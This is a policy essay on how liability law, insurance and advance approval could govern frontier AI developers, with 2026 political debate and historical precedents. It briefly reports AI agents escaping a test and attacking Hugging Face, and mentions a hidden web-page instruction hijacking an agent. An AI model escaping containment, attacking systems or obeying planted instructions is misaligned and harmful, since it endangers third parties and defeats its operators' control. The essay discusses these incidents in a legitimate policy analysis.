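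Weil acknowledges that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. That requirement would also protect most developers that spent heavily on safety, even if they had exposed the public to $100 million of expected harm. A legislature could drop the requirement but not the constitutional limit. Punitive damages can therefore make a developer more cautious, but they can't make it pay for the risk of a catastrophe unless the Supreme Court greatly changes how it reads the Constitution.

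### Could compulsory insurance close the gap?

Developers with insurance would pay premiums before any accident happened. Victims of a large accident could also receive more, because the insurer's assets would be available as well as the developer's. Insurance might help with overconfidence too, since the developer that most underestimates a danger is likely to be the first to take the risk, and its annual premium would be based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of its own.

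Insurance depends on liability, though, because a developer that will never have to pay its victims has little to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy paper, points out that insurance by itself probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Insurers try to counter this problem, called moral hazard, by leaving customers with part of each loss, inspecting them, charging the riskier ones more and refusing to cover those that behave badly.

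Cristian Trout is probably the most persistent advocate of compulsory insurance for frontier developers. (He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in the outcome.) In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposes that developers should be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same accident. Its liability would be capped, because nobody will sell unlimited insurance at a price a developer can afford.

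A company's assets already limit the damages it can pay, so a legal limit on liability wouldn't necessarily reduce the pressure on a developer. A developer with $5 billion would face more financial pressure than it does now if it had to insure itself up to a limit of $25 billion. The same limit would greatly reduce the amount Alphabet could have to pay. Trout suggests that a limit much above $200 billion would probably lead to fewer releases rather than more care.

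In later work, Trout explains why a law that required every AI company to carry $100 million of cover, with the usual exclusions, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters, as they already exclude war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own. Trout would instead require only a handful of frontier developers to carry insurance, but for at least about $2 billion each, with no captives and no exclusions for disasters such as a biological attack.

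Nobody sells such a policy now. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, and the market would probably fail above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. To create a market, he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, regulators could force commercial insurers to share the risk.

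Suppose the company with $5 billion buys insurance at a premium equal to the expected cost of its claims. With $2 billion of insurance, moving from the basic to the advanced safety regime would lower its premium by $10 million and its own expected loss by $25 million, which together are less than the $40 million cost of the move. With more than $3 billion of insurance, the advanced regime would pay for itself. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and even that would not make the comprehensive regime worthwhile.

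These calculations assume that the premium falls when the developer becomes safer. If the insurer can't tell the basic regime from the advanced one, the premium stays the same and the developer has no more reason to improve than before.

Insurance also conflicts with Weil's proposal to expand punitive damages. Some scholars would restrict them because they make liability harder to insure, and California doesn't let companies insure against them at all. Trout worries that under negligence law, a single insurer might try to keep industry standards low, since a company that meets the usual standard often escapes liability. He therefore prefers strict liability, but Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability gives companies near bankruptcy worse incentives.

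Consumers would all share the cost of strict liability through higher prices. Geistfeld notes that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victims' own health insurance already covers. Because consumers pay for both, they gain from strict liability only if the extra safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs.

### What happened with nuclear power

Many of these proposals are modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Henson would adapt for AI. Before it passed, electricity companies had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Act now provides layers of cover, with about $500 million from private insurers and about $13 billion from all the reactor operators together, backed by the government. Under the international Paris Convention, the layers are at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the national government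 and €300 million from the member governments jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

The insurers seem to have understood the risk fairly well. A group of them formed American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to inspect each plant and adds surcharges for those that look more dangerous. Trout reports that these surcharges match the findings of government inspectors reasonably well. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from the premiums that the insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. By 1992, the accident record had shown that the insurers' estimate was closer.

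Nuclear operators all have to contribute after a large accident, and they share a reputation, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

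This is encouraging, but nuclear plants have also had a powerful federal regulator that licenses and inspects them, so it's hard to tell how much of their safety record comes from insurance. The insurers carry only a small part of the risk. After inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover than it did in 1957.

AI is harder to insure in other ways. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Last year's inspection of a reactor is still useful today, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times since then. Insurers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident. A radiation leak is fairly easy to recognise as a nuclear accident, but it is harder to say whether a cyberattack that a criminal planned partly with a chatbot is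 an AI accident.

### What happened with cybersecurity

Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of break-ins and data theft, is a much less encouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand it. Both government and business hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to customers that used them.

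Cyber insurers have mostly failed to improve their customers' security, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Insurers rely on long questionnaires, which can't show whether a safeguard is working. A company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Thorough inspections cost money and annoy customers, who can go to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that improves its security may save nothing.

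A surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised cyber insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to insure, because companies don't report most accidents and the technology changes too fast for old claims to predict new ones. Many customers also depend on the same few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

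Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole quite well. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, they paid out only 32% of the premiums they collected. He blames the later surge on the pandemic, when millions of people suddenly began working from home. This is good evidence that insurers can make money from cyber risk, but he accepts that it does little to show whether they can tell careful customers from careless ones, which is what matters for deterrence.

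He has two better replies. A premium that rises with the size of a business can still discourage a developer from deploying its models too widely, even if it doesn't make each model safer. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But that precaution was well understood, and insurers can't demand a reliable way to control an advanced agent if nobody has found one.

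Like cybersecurity, frontier AI changes fast and faces hackers who try to exploit it, but like nuclear power, it has very few companies to insure. An insurer with five customers, each carrying billions of dollars of cover, could afford to inspect all of them closely. It wouldn't lose them to a laxer competitor if the law gave them no other choice of insurer. But it would need engineers who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. Trout suggests that the developers could lend some of these engineers to a mutual insurer, as nuclear companies have lent staff for inspections. The engineers, however, would be judging their employer's competitors and would eventually return to their old jobs.

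## Can lawsuits replace advance approval of AI models?

Lawsuits can't replace advance checks when the danger is a catastrophe, because a disaster could bankrupt the developer or be impossible to trace to it. They work fairly well for injuries like those alleged in *Raine*, where the family knows which company to sue and the company can afford to pay. The strictest advance check is advance approval, which bars a developer from training or releasing a model until a regulator permits it. Some opponents of approval support milder checks.

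### The exchange of September 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models.

An agreement among competing developers about when to release products might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering the justification. Lawfare warned that a detailed pact on release timing might be one of these. Amodei therefore wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to The Next Web's *Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver* (2026). Two days later, Altman said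 OpenAI did not intend to wait for one.

Amodei had come closer to asking for advance approval in June. He wanted mandatory testing for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that the companies were free to slow down. Because they were the frontier, he said, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told them to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability".

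Sacks favoured some standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), an account of his interview with Bloomberg by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Amodei also wants outside auditors, so the two men disagree mainly about whether outsiders should be able to stop a release and whether competitors should be allowed to coordinate.

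Sacks's advice on coordination is hard for companies to follow. A company can lawfully slow down on its own, but it may lose customers to competitors that don't. If the companies agree with one another to slow down, as he suggested, they risk the kind of antitrust suit that four consumers filed within days.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also thought existing law was enough to act on. She wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). But she was writing about law enforcers, not private plaintiffs, and said enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous, unvetted or defective products.

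Khan relied partly on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934), which concerned a company that made buying sweets a gamble for children by putting a penny in a few of the pieces. Manufacturers who thought this immoral lost business unless they copied it. The Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission stop the practice as unfair competition, even though it was not criminal. Khan suggested that the same law could apply to a developer that behaves dangerously, knowing that its rivals may feel compelled to follow. This would address the race between developers directly, without requiring an injured plaintiff. But only the commission can enforce that law, so this approach depends on the government's willingness to act.

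### Did any company ask for immunity?

On 15 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that AI labs would get no liability exemptions. He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold them "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Sacks also said the companies should not demand an antitrust or liability exemption in return for making their products safe.

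The requests reported that month were mostly for protection from antitrust suits, although these statements make it sound as if the companies had asked for protection from injury suits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. Neither the three steps in Amodei's September plan nor the five principles for legislation he proposed in November included immunity from injury suits.

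But earlier in 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Companies could also gain immunity indirectly. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, wrote in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies had asked for a regulator of their own and for federal law to displace state laws. Injury law is mostly state law, so a broadly worded federal statute could block injury suits without mentioning immunity.

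### Why did political opponents agree?

Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), whereas Khan is known for her hard line on technology companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who takes the dangers more seriously than Sacks does, also wanted to make developers liable instead of giving them an antitrust exemption.

They share a distrust of the leading AI companies' motives. If the largest developers helped write the approval rules and could legally coordinate, they might use both powers to keep out competitors. Alvaro Bedoya, another former commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, feared a "cartel of billionaire AI companies". The commission's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair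 Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Liability appeals both to people who distrust regulators and to people who distrust corporations. It requires no new agency that AI companies could capture, and it holds those companies to the same rules as other businesses.

Liability can still favor large companies over small ones, because a rich company can survive a lawsuit that would destroy a start-up. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for accidents in other companies' apps might prefer to build the apps itself.

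The agreement is limited, because Sacks treats liability as a reason not to require approval. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, supports liability but calls the choice between liability and approval a false dichotomy in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He observes that the Trump administration had done nothing about OpenAI's series of security incidents. He also says that liability is pointless without the right regulation. That goes too far, because several families have won settlements under existing law.

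Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, favours liability for a different reason. He said he had no wish to side with Sacks, but thought Sacks had raised a key issue. He sees the history of the large technology companies over the past quarter century as one of passing costs to others (Talking Points Memo).

Marshall made the argument at greater length in 2023, in Talking Points Memo's *Feral AI and the Question of Externalities*. He wrote that the ruin of old businesses by new technology is an accepted part of capitalism, but he compared many of the AI industry's harms to those of a nuclear plant that dumps its used fuel in the local river. The company keeps the profit while the public bears the risk. He thought competition made this worse, because Microsoft and Google each had much to gain from releasing an AI search engine first, whether or not it was ready.

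This is a good argument for making developers pay, but it doesn't show that lawsuits are the best way to do it. A tax or a compulsory safety test would also move costs back to the developer. And many of the harms Marshall has in mind are too diffuse for a lawsuit. If social media makes a whole society angrier, no individual can easily prove an injury, and the same is true of many possible effects of AI.

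### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors. Applied to AI, these factors favor different choices for a chatbot that encourages a suicide and a model that helps a terrorist start a pandemic.

| Factor | Chatbot suicide | AI-assisted pandemic |
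| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows more about the risk | The developer | The developer knows the model, but governments know more about weapons |
| Whether the injurer can pay | Usually yes | No |
| Whether it might escape a suit | Less likely, because there is a record | Quite likely |
| What each system costs to run | Liability is probably cheaper | Regulation is probably worth its cost |

A company that runs a risky activity usually understands it better than a regulator does, which favours liability. A chatbot developer can see how distressed users behave and quickly try out different safeguards. A regulator would struggle to write detailed rules for millions of unpredictable conversations.

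A developer also knows more than the government about how its model works. But it may not know which piece of advice would remove the last obstacle to building a weapon, and some of what it would need to know is secret. A regulator can also compare results from all the developers, while each developer sees mainly its own. But a regulator with too few engineers might run the wrong tests and approve a dangerous model. So for catastrophes, the difference in knowledge doesn't clearly favour either lawsuits or advance approval.

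OpenAI could pay a multimillion-dollar verdict over one death, and probably many such verdicts. No developer could pay for the harm from a pandemic, so the threat of damages would give developers too little reason to prevent one. A regulator can order a precaution whether or not the company could pay for the disaster.

A company may avoid a suit because the harm is spread among many people, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace. A suicide that follows long conversations with a chatbot is comparatively easy to investigate, because there is usually a record of the conversations. If the same chatbot made 100,000 users slightly more isolated, few of them would have a claim worth a lawyer's time.

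If a terrorist used an AI model to cause a pandemic, investigators might never find out. He could have died, destroyed his computer or used an open model that left no records. Even if investigators identified the model, the victims would have to show that he would have failed without it.

Liability can cost less to administer than advance approval, because courts act mostly after someone is hurt and most claims settle, while regulators have to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. That makes liability attractive for chatbots, because there are many products, their developers update them often, and most conversations hurt nobody.

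There are only a handful of frontier developers, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each submit four models a year for approval. If each review costs $10 million and the delay costs another $40 million, the system costs $1 billion a year. It would break even if it reduced the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one hundredth of a percentage point. Most of the cost in this example comes from delay, so the regulator's speed matters more than its budget. If its tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, the country gets no benefit from the $1 billion.

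For the pandemic, the second and third factors strongly favor regulation. An attack by escaped agents falls in between. Investigators might use computer logs to trace it to the developer, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, but the damage from a much larger attack could still exceed the developer's assets.

Advance approval would have to come early enough to prevent harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that examined models only before their public release might have examined this one too late to prevent the attack.

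### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan published an article calling tort law the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he had concluded that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

Ramakrishnan still supports negligence suits. But the threat of a suit discourages developers from looking for dangers that few other people could find, and he thinks no change to liability rules, by judges or legislators, could adequately solve this problem.

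He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks. This would not necessarily require a licence for every model. An independent auditor of the kind Sacks supports could partly meet the demand if it could see unreleased models and the developer could not choose what to show it. But an auditor that could only publish a report could not stop a developer from taking the risk anyway.

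Ramakrishnan's two positions are closer than they appear. The United States had little regulation of frontier models in both 2024 and 2026, and tort law could be the best tool available and still not be good enough. His later view is better supported because it considers how liability affects a company's willingness to look for problems.

### How could the two work together?

Shavell thought a country could use both regulation and liability. Regulators know too little about each company to set the ideal standard for it, so he would have them set a minimum and rely on liability to encourage companies to exceed it.

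For example, suppose a regulator requires every developer to spend $2 million on security testing for its agents. That might be enough for an agent that books restaurants, but one that manages hospital computers might need $20 million of testing, and its developer is more likely than the regulator to know this. The prospect of having to compensate injured patients gives the developer a reason to spend the other $18 million. A developer too poor to compensate them may have less reason to do the extra testing, but it must still spend the required $2 million.

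Lawsuits and advance approval can also improve each other. If a developer skips a test that the law requires, an injured person may be able to use the violation to prove carelessness. A regulator's records can show what the developer knew, and a lawsuit can expose a danger that the regulator missed.

But giving plaintiffs access to those records could make developers less frank with the regulator. American aviation law has a partial solution. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, including its conclusions about probable cause, as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can generally use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let a victim prove that an agent had escaped during a test but keep the regulator's opinion about who was to blame out of court.

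Anthropic has proposed a law that would divide cases between regulators and courts roughly as Shavell's factors suggest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the law would apply only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, so the courts would still handle a single suicide.

The European Union also combines liability with regulation. It decided to treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act does not make them wait for a licence.

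### Should obeying the regulator be a defence?

If a regulator approves a model and the model then injures someone, the developer will argue that it did everything the law required. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence, because the rule may be outdated or incomplete. When Ford built the Pinto at issue in *Grimshaw*, for instance, no federal standard yet covered fuel leaks in rear-end collisions.

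Congress can make approval a much stronger defence, and two Supreme Court cases about medical products show how much its strength depends on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a rigorous review, and the statute barred states from adding their own requirements. The Court held that these requirements included duties under state injury law, so the patient's claims failed.

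In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with a nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the drug statute had no similar clause, and the Court let her keep her award. The Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits could reveal dangers the agency didn't know about.

Whether an approval process for AI "supersedes product liability", as Sacks fears, would depend on how Congress wrote it. Most brand-name drugs are subject to both approval and liability.

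A full defence would have some advantages. The developer would know in advance what it had to do and would have a reason to cooperate with the regulator, and jurors could not second-guess experts who had spent months examining the model.

But Shavell pointed out that if obeying the rules always protected companies from liability, none would do more than the rules required. Companies would also gain more from lobbying for weak rules. These problems would be especially serious for AI, because a test could be out of date within months. Michigan adopted a similar rule for drugs in 1995, when it barred most injury suits over drugs that the FDA had approved. It repealed the law in 2023 after years of complaints from patients who could not sue.

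A narrower defence seems better. It would cover only the risks the regulator had examined, and only if the developer had told the regulator everything relevant and kept it informed. A review of whether a model could help build a biological weapon does not cover how the model talks to a depressed teenager, so it should not affect the teenager's claim.

Legislators could also make the defence apply only to punitive damages. New Jersey has such a statute for FDA-approved drugs, with an exception for manufacturers that knowingly withheld or misrepresented required information. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that had been honest with the regulator would still owe compensation to people it carelessly injured, but not punitive damages for a risk the regulator had knowingly accepted.

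## Why is the role of trial lawyers disputed?

If liability is going to restrain frontier developers, trial lawyers will bring most of the lawsuits. In American politics, the term means lawyers who represent injured plaintiffs, usually for a share of the award. Critics object that these lawyers choose cases for profit, and that their settlements become rules for whole industries. Defenders answer that lawyers paid this way need no government budget and will sue companies that regulators leave alone. In other industries, trial lawyers have been good at finding out what companies knew, but much worse at weighing what a product is worth to people outside the lawsuit.

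### Which cases are worth bringing?

A lawyer who works for a contingency fee is investing her own money and months of her time in the case. Before agreeing to take it, she has to estimate:

expected profit = fee share × chance of winning × recovery − cost of the case

The table applies this to four possible cases against a developer, with invented figures and a fee of one third.

| Case | Recovery if she wins | Chance of winning | Expected fee | Cost | Expected profit |
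| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A teenager's suicide after long chatbot conversations | $6 million | 50% | $1 million | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| An AI sales agent cheats a customer | $20,000 | 60% | $4,000 | $50,000 | −$46,000 |
| An illness in a pandemic that a model may have helped to start | $6 million | 1% | $20,000 | $3 million | −$2.98 million |
| A dangerous model that has not hurt anyone | $0 | n/a | $0 | $500,000 | −$500,000 |

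Only the first case is worth bringing, because the loss is large, the conversations are on record, and jurors will sympathise with the family. The customer has a good claim, but it is too small, and the pandemic victim's large claim is too hard to prove. Lawyers choosing cases this way do not consider the danger to the rest of society, so the number of lawsuits about a risk is a poor guide to how serious it is.

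People with small claims can sue without a lawyer. Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, describes a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who spends most days reading documents from people who have no lawyer. Some can't afford one, and others have cases too weak or too small to interest one. Chatbots now help them write their claims. If AI also makes lawyers' work much cheaper, more small cases against developers will become worth bringing.

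Lawyers can also make small cases profitable by combining them. Suppose that many users needed psychiatric treatment after using the same chatbot, and that each has a 50% chance of recovering $300,000. The expected fee is $50,000 per client. The firm must spend $20,000 on each client's case, plus $600,000 on work that serves all of them, such as studying the developer's internal documents. On average, it would lose $570,000 with one client, break even with 20, and make $29.4 million with 1,000.

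The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually sides with business, says large litigations "do not typically come about organically". Their backers study how a campaign might develop over five to ten years, then advertise for plaintiffs and try to align themselves with state attorneys general. Law firms also have a financial incentive to sign up people with weak claims, because a company being sued may prefer to settle with the whole group rather than examine each case.

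Some of the money comes from litigation funders, investors who pay a case's costs in return for part of the proceeds. American funders of commercial cases managed about $16 billion in 2024, according to the broker Westfleet Advisors. Funding lets a small firm survive years of litigation against a company like OpenAI, but it also gives a third party an interest in when the case settles.

States can also hire private firms for a share of the recovery. This lets a small attorney general's office sue a large company without asking the legislature for money, but it gives the firm a financial stake in how the state uses its power. In a 2010 lead paint case, the California Supreme Court allowed such arrangements as long as government lawyers stay in control. Florida, one of the states suing OpenAI, generally caps a firm's fee at $50 million per contract.

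### Would liability spread to ordinary software?

Dean Ball's main worry is that successful lawsuits over AI models will lead to suits over ordinary software. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he describes an informal protection from liability that software developers have had for decades. It exists because most of the harm they cause is not physical, nobody agrees on what careful programming is, and customers accept contracts that disclaim liability. But it is hard to draw a line between AI and other software, so Ball fears that allowing suits over AI would erode this protection and could halt the industry that has driven American growth for at least two decades.

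He points out that several successful technologies had legal protection from injury suits, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. This is some evidence that protection helps innovation, but Congress tends to protect technologies it already considers valuable, and carmakers have kept innovating without general protection from such suits.

Ball is probably right that a ruling about a chatbot would encourage suits over other software. But negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses, which are most of the harm a faulty spreadsheet or payroll program causes. The risk of suits is greater for programs that can injure people, such as one that controls a medical device, but the argument for denying victims a remedy is weaker in those cases.

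Ball jokes that trial lawyers, like all businessmen, "enjoy expanding their total addressable market". But he thinks most advocates of liability aren't craven or cynical, and that they have a point. He doubts that a small business should bear the whole loss when a hidden instruction on a web page makes its AI agent harm someone else.

Ball's more experimental suggestion is that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The developer would give a florist generous protection and a hospital less. Developers who took part would be immune from injury suits. One reader objected that the hard case is an injured stranger who has no contract with anybody. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for strangers, but a hospital patient would have no part in negotiating the amount. He also says the scheme would not cover catastrophes.

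He is equally doubtful about the people who decide these cases. Replying to readers in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that judges and juries are, on the evidence, not well suited to increasingly technical decisions. In the best-known study of juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided thousands of civil trials, and reported in 1966 that the judges agreed with the jury about liability 78% of the time. This gives some reason to doubt that juries are the main problem, but it does not show that judges or juries could assess the design of a frontier model. A jury also sees one victim and one developer, while a regulator can consider everyone who uses the model.

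### How large is the "litigation tax"?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole liability system. Its paper *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* borrows the phrase "litigation tax" from Peter Huber, who argued in the 1980s that lawsuits raise prices for everyone and keep products off the market. The paper also relies on George Priest, a Yale law professor who called civil courts "the most powerful regulatory institution of the modern state" and thought that the expansion of liability in the 1960s and 1970s had mostly moved wealth around and had made the country poorer.

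Applied to AI, the argument against trial lawyers is that many parties handle a frontier model before it harms anyone, so litigation over who was at fault would take years. The resulting precedent would be about a model that nobody uses any more. Meanwhile, developers would avoid risky but useful products, and only the largest could afford the lawyers.

The social media cases show that the delay is real, but the cost figures are less convincing. Huber put the tax at $300 billion a year in 1988, mostly by applying an estimate of doctors' defensive spending to the entire economy. R Street claims that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the tort system goes to lawyers and administration. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby and a critic of trial lawyers, put the figure at 47 cents in a 2022 report. Even in asbestos litigation, which is notoriously expensive, the research organisation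 RAND found that claimants kept about 42 cents of each dollar.

A system that spends 47 cents for every 53 cents it delivers is still a very expensive way to compensate people. That expense is easier to justify if the lawsuits also prevent injuries.

R Street also complains that arbitration clauses, limits on class actions and rules about who may sue keep many injured people out of court. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same courts expose developers to too many claims. Both may be true if small, strong claims are blocked while large, weak ones lead to settlements, but then making strong claims easier to bring would help as much as restricting weak ones.

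### Rules that no legislature voted for

A company that settles often promises to change how it does business, and its competitors may make the same change to avoid being sued. Robert Reich, who was labour secretary under President Clinton, called suits against tobacco and gun companies "faux legislation" in 2000, although he had little sympathy for the companies. The economist Kip Viscusi, who had testified for tobacco companies, similarly criticised what he called regulation through litigation. If OpenAI settled with the states suing it, lawyers might decide in private how chatbots talk to millions of teenagers.

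This objection is serious when a settlement governs a whole industry, but much weaker when it only pays one family. Voters do have some control, because most states elect their attorneys general and legislatures can overrule the courts.

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, opposes new AI statutes that would let private lawyers sue over violations that hurt nobody and collect the penalties. One of its examples is a law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per message. Lawyers filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before, and one verdict came to $925 million before an appeals court sent the damages back for reconsideration. In another example, a woman sued more than 600 hotels over how their websites described access for disabled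 guests, though she had no plans to stay at them.

A similar AI law might produce thousands of suits over missing labels and none over a poorly contained AI agent. But Goldberg and Hansen accept that private lawyers should represent people with real injuries and that existing law already lets them, so their argument is not an objection to cases like *Raine*.

### Cigarettes, small aircraft and vaccines

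R Street names tobacco and small aircraft among the industries where litigation failed, and critics often cite vaccines as a third. The three cases turned out quite differently.

Smokers brought about 800 suits against cigarette makers between the 1950s and the early 1990s, and the companies paid them nothing. Then the states, most of them with the help of private law firms, sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In November 1998, the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising.

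The tobacco settlement is the clearest example of what Reich and Viscusi disliked. The payments work much like a tax because they depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell. The two largest companies immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. A bill to enact a larger national deal had failed in the Senate five months before the settlement. Arbitrators awarded the private lawyers for Florida, Mississippi and Texas $8.2 billion. According to the Government Accountability Office, the states put only about 3.5% of the money they received from 2000 to 2005 into tobacco control.

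Smoking fell from 24% of American adults in 1998 to about 12% in 2022. The price increase from the settlement must have helped, but states also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors, so nobody can attribute the whole decline to the settlement. Still, it seems wrong to call the settlement a failure, because the suits changed an industry that Congress had largely left alone for decades, though they did so very late.

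The cigarette companies feared that firms outside the tobacco settlement would undercut them, so the states passed laws requiring those firms to put money aside for future claims. Anyone who hopes for a similar settlement with the largest frontier AI developers should worry that its terms could also burden their smaller competitors.

At first glance, trial lawyers appear to have destroyed the American small-aircraft industry. American companies shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. By the industry's figures, its annual liability costs rose from about $24 million in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production.

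But shipments had already fallen to about 4,300 by 1982, before liability costs peaked. The country was in a recession, interest rates and fuel prices were high, and pilots could buy plenty of good used planes. Production recovered after 1994, but in 2000 it was still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. So liability probably deepened the decline without being its main cause.

The 1994 law also let economists test whether the suits had made flying safer. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes before and after they became too old for their makers to be sued. They found in a 2012 paper that accidents became less likely once the manufacturer's liability ended, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This result may apply to businesses that decide how much freedom to give an AI agent. We can infer little from it about strangers, who can't protect themselves by being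 careful. The law also left manufacturers liable for newer planes, so they still had a reason to design them well.

A rule like this could not give AI developers much relief. Aircraft manufacturers were paying for accidents in planes they had built decades earlier, whereas a frontier developer may replace a model within months.

The strongest evidence for critics of trial lawyers comes from vaccines. Between 1978 and 1981, plaintiffs filed nine suits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a compensation scheme, funded by a small tax on each dose, and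 required families to use it before they could sue. The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion.

Many of the families believed the vaccine had caused permanent brain damage, but later research gave little support to this. In a small study from 2006, 11 of 14 patients whose illness doctors had blamed on the vaccine had mutations in a gene linked to severe epilepsy. The courts could easily have driven a vaccine that saves many lives off the market over injuries it mostly had not caused.

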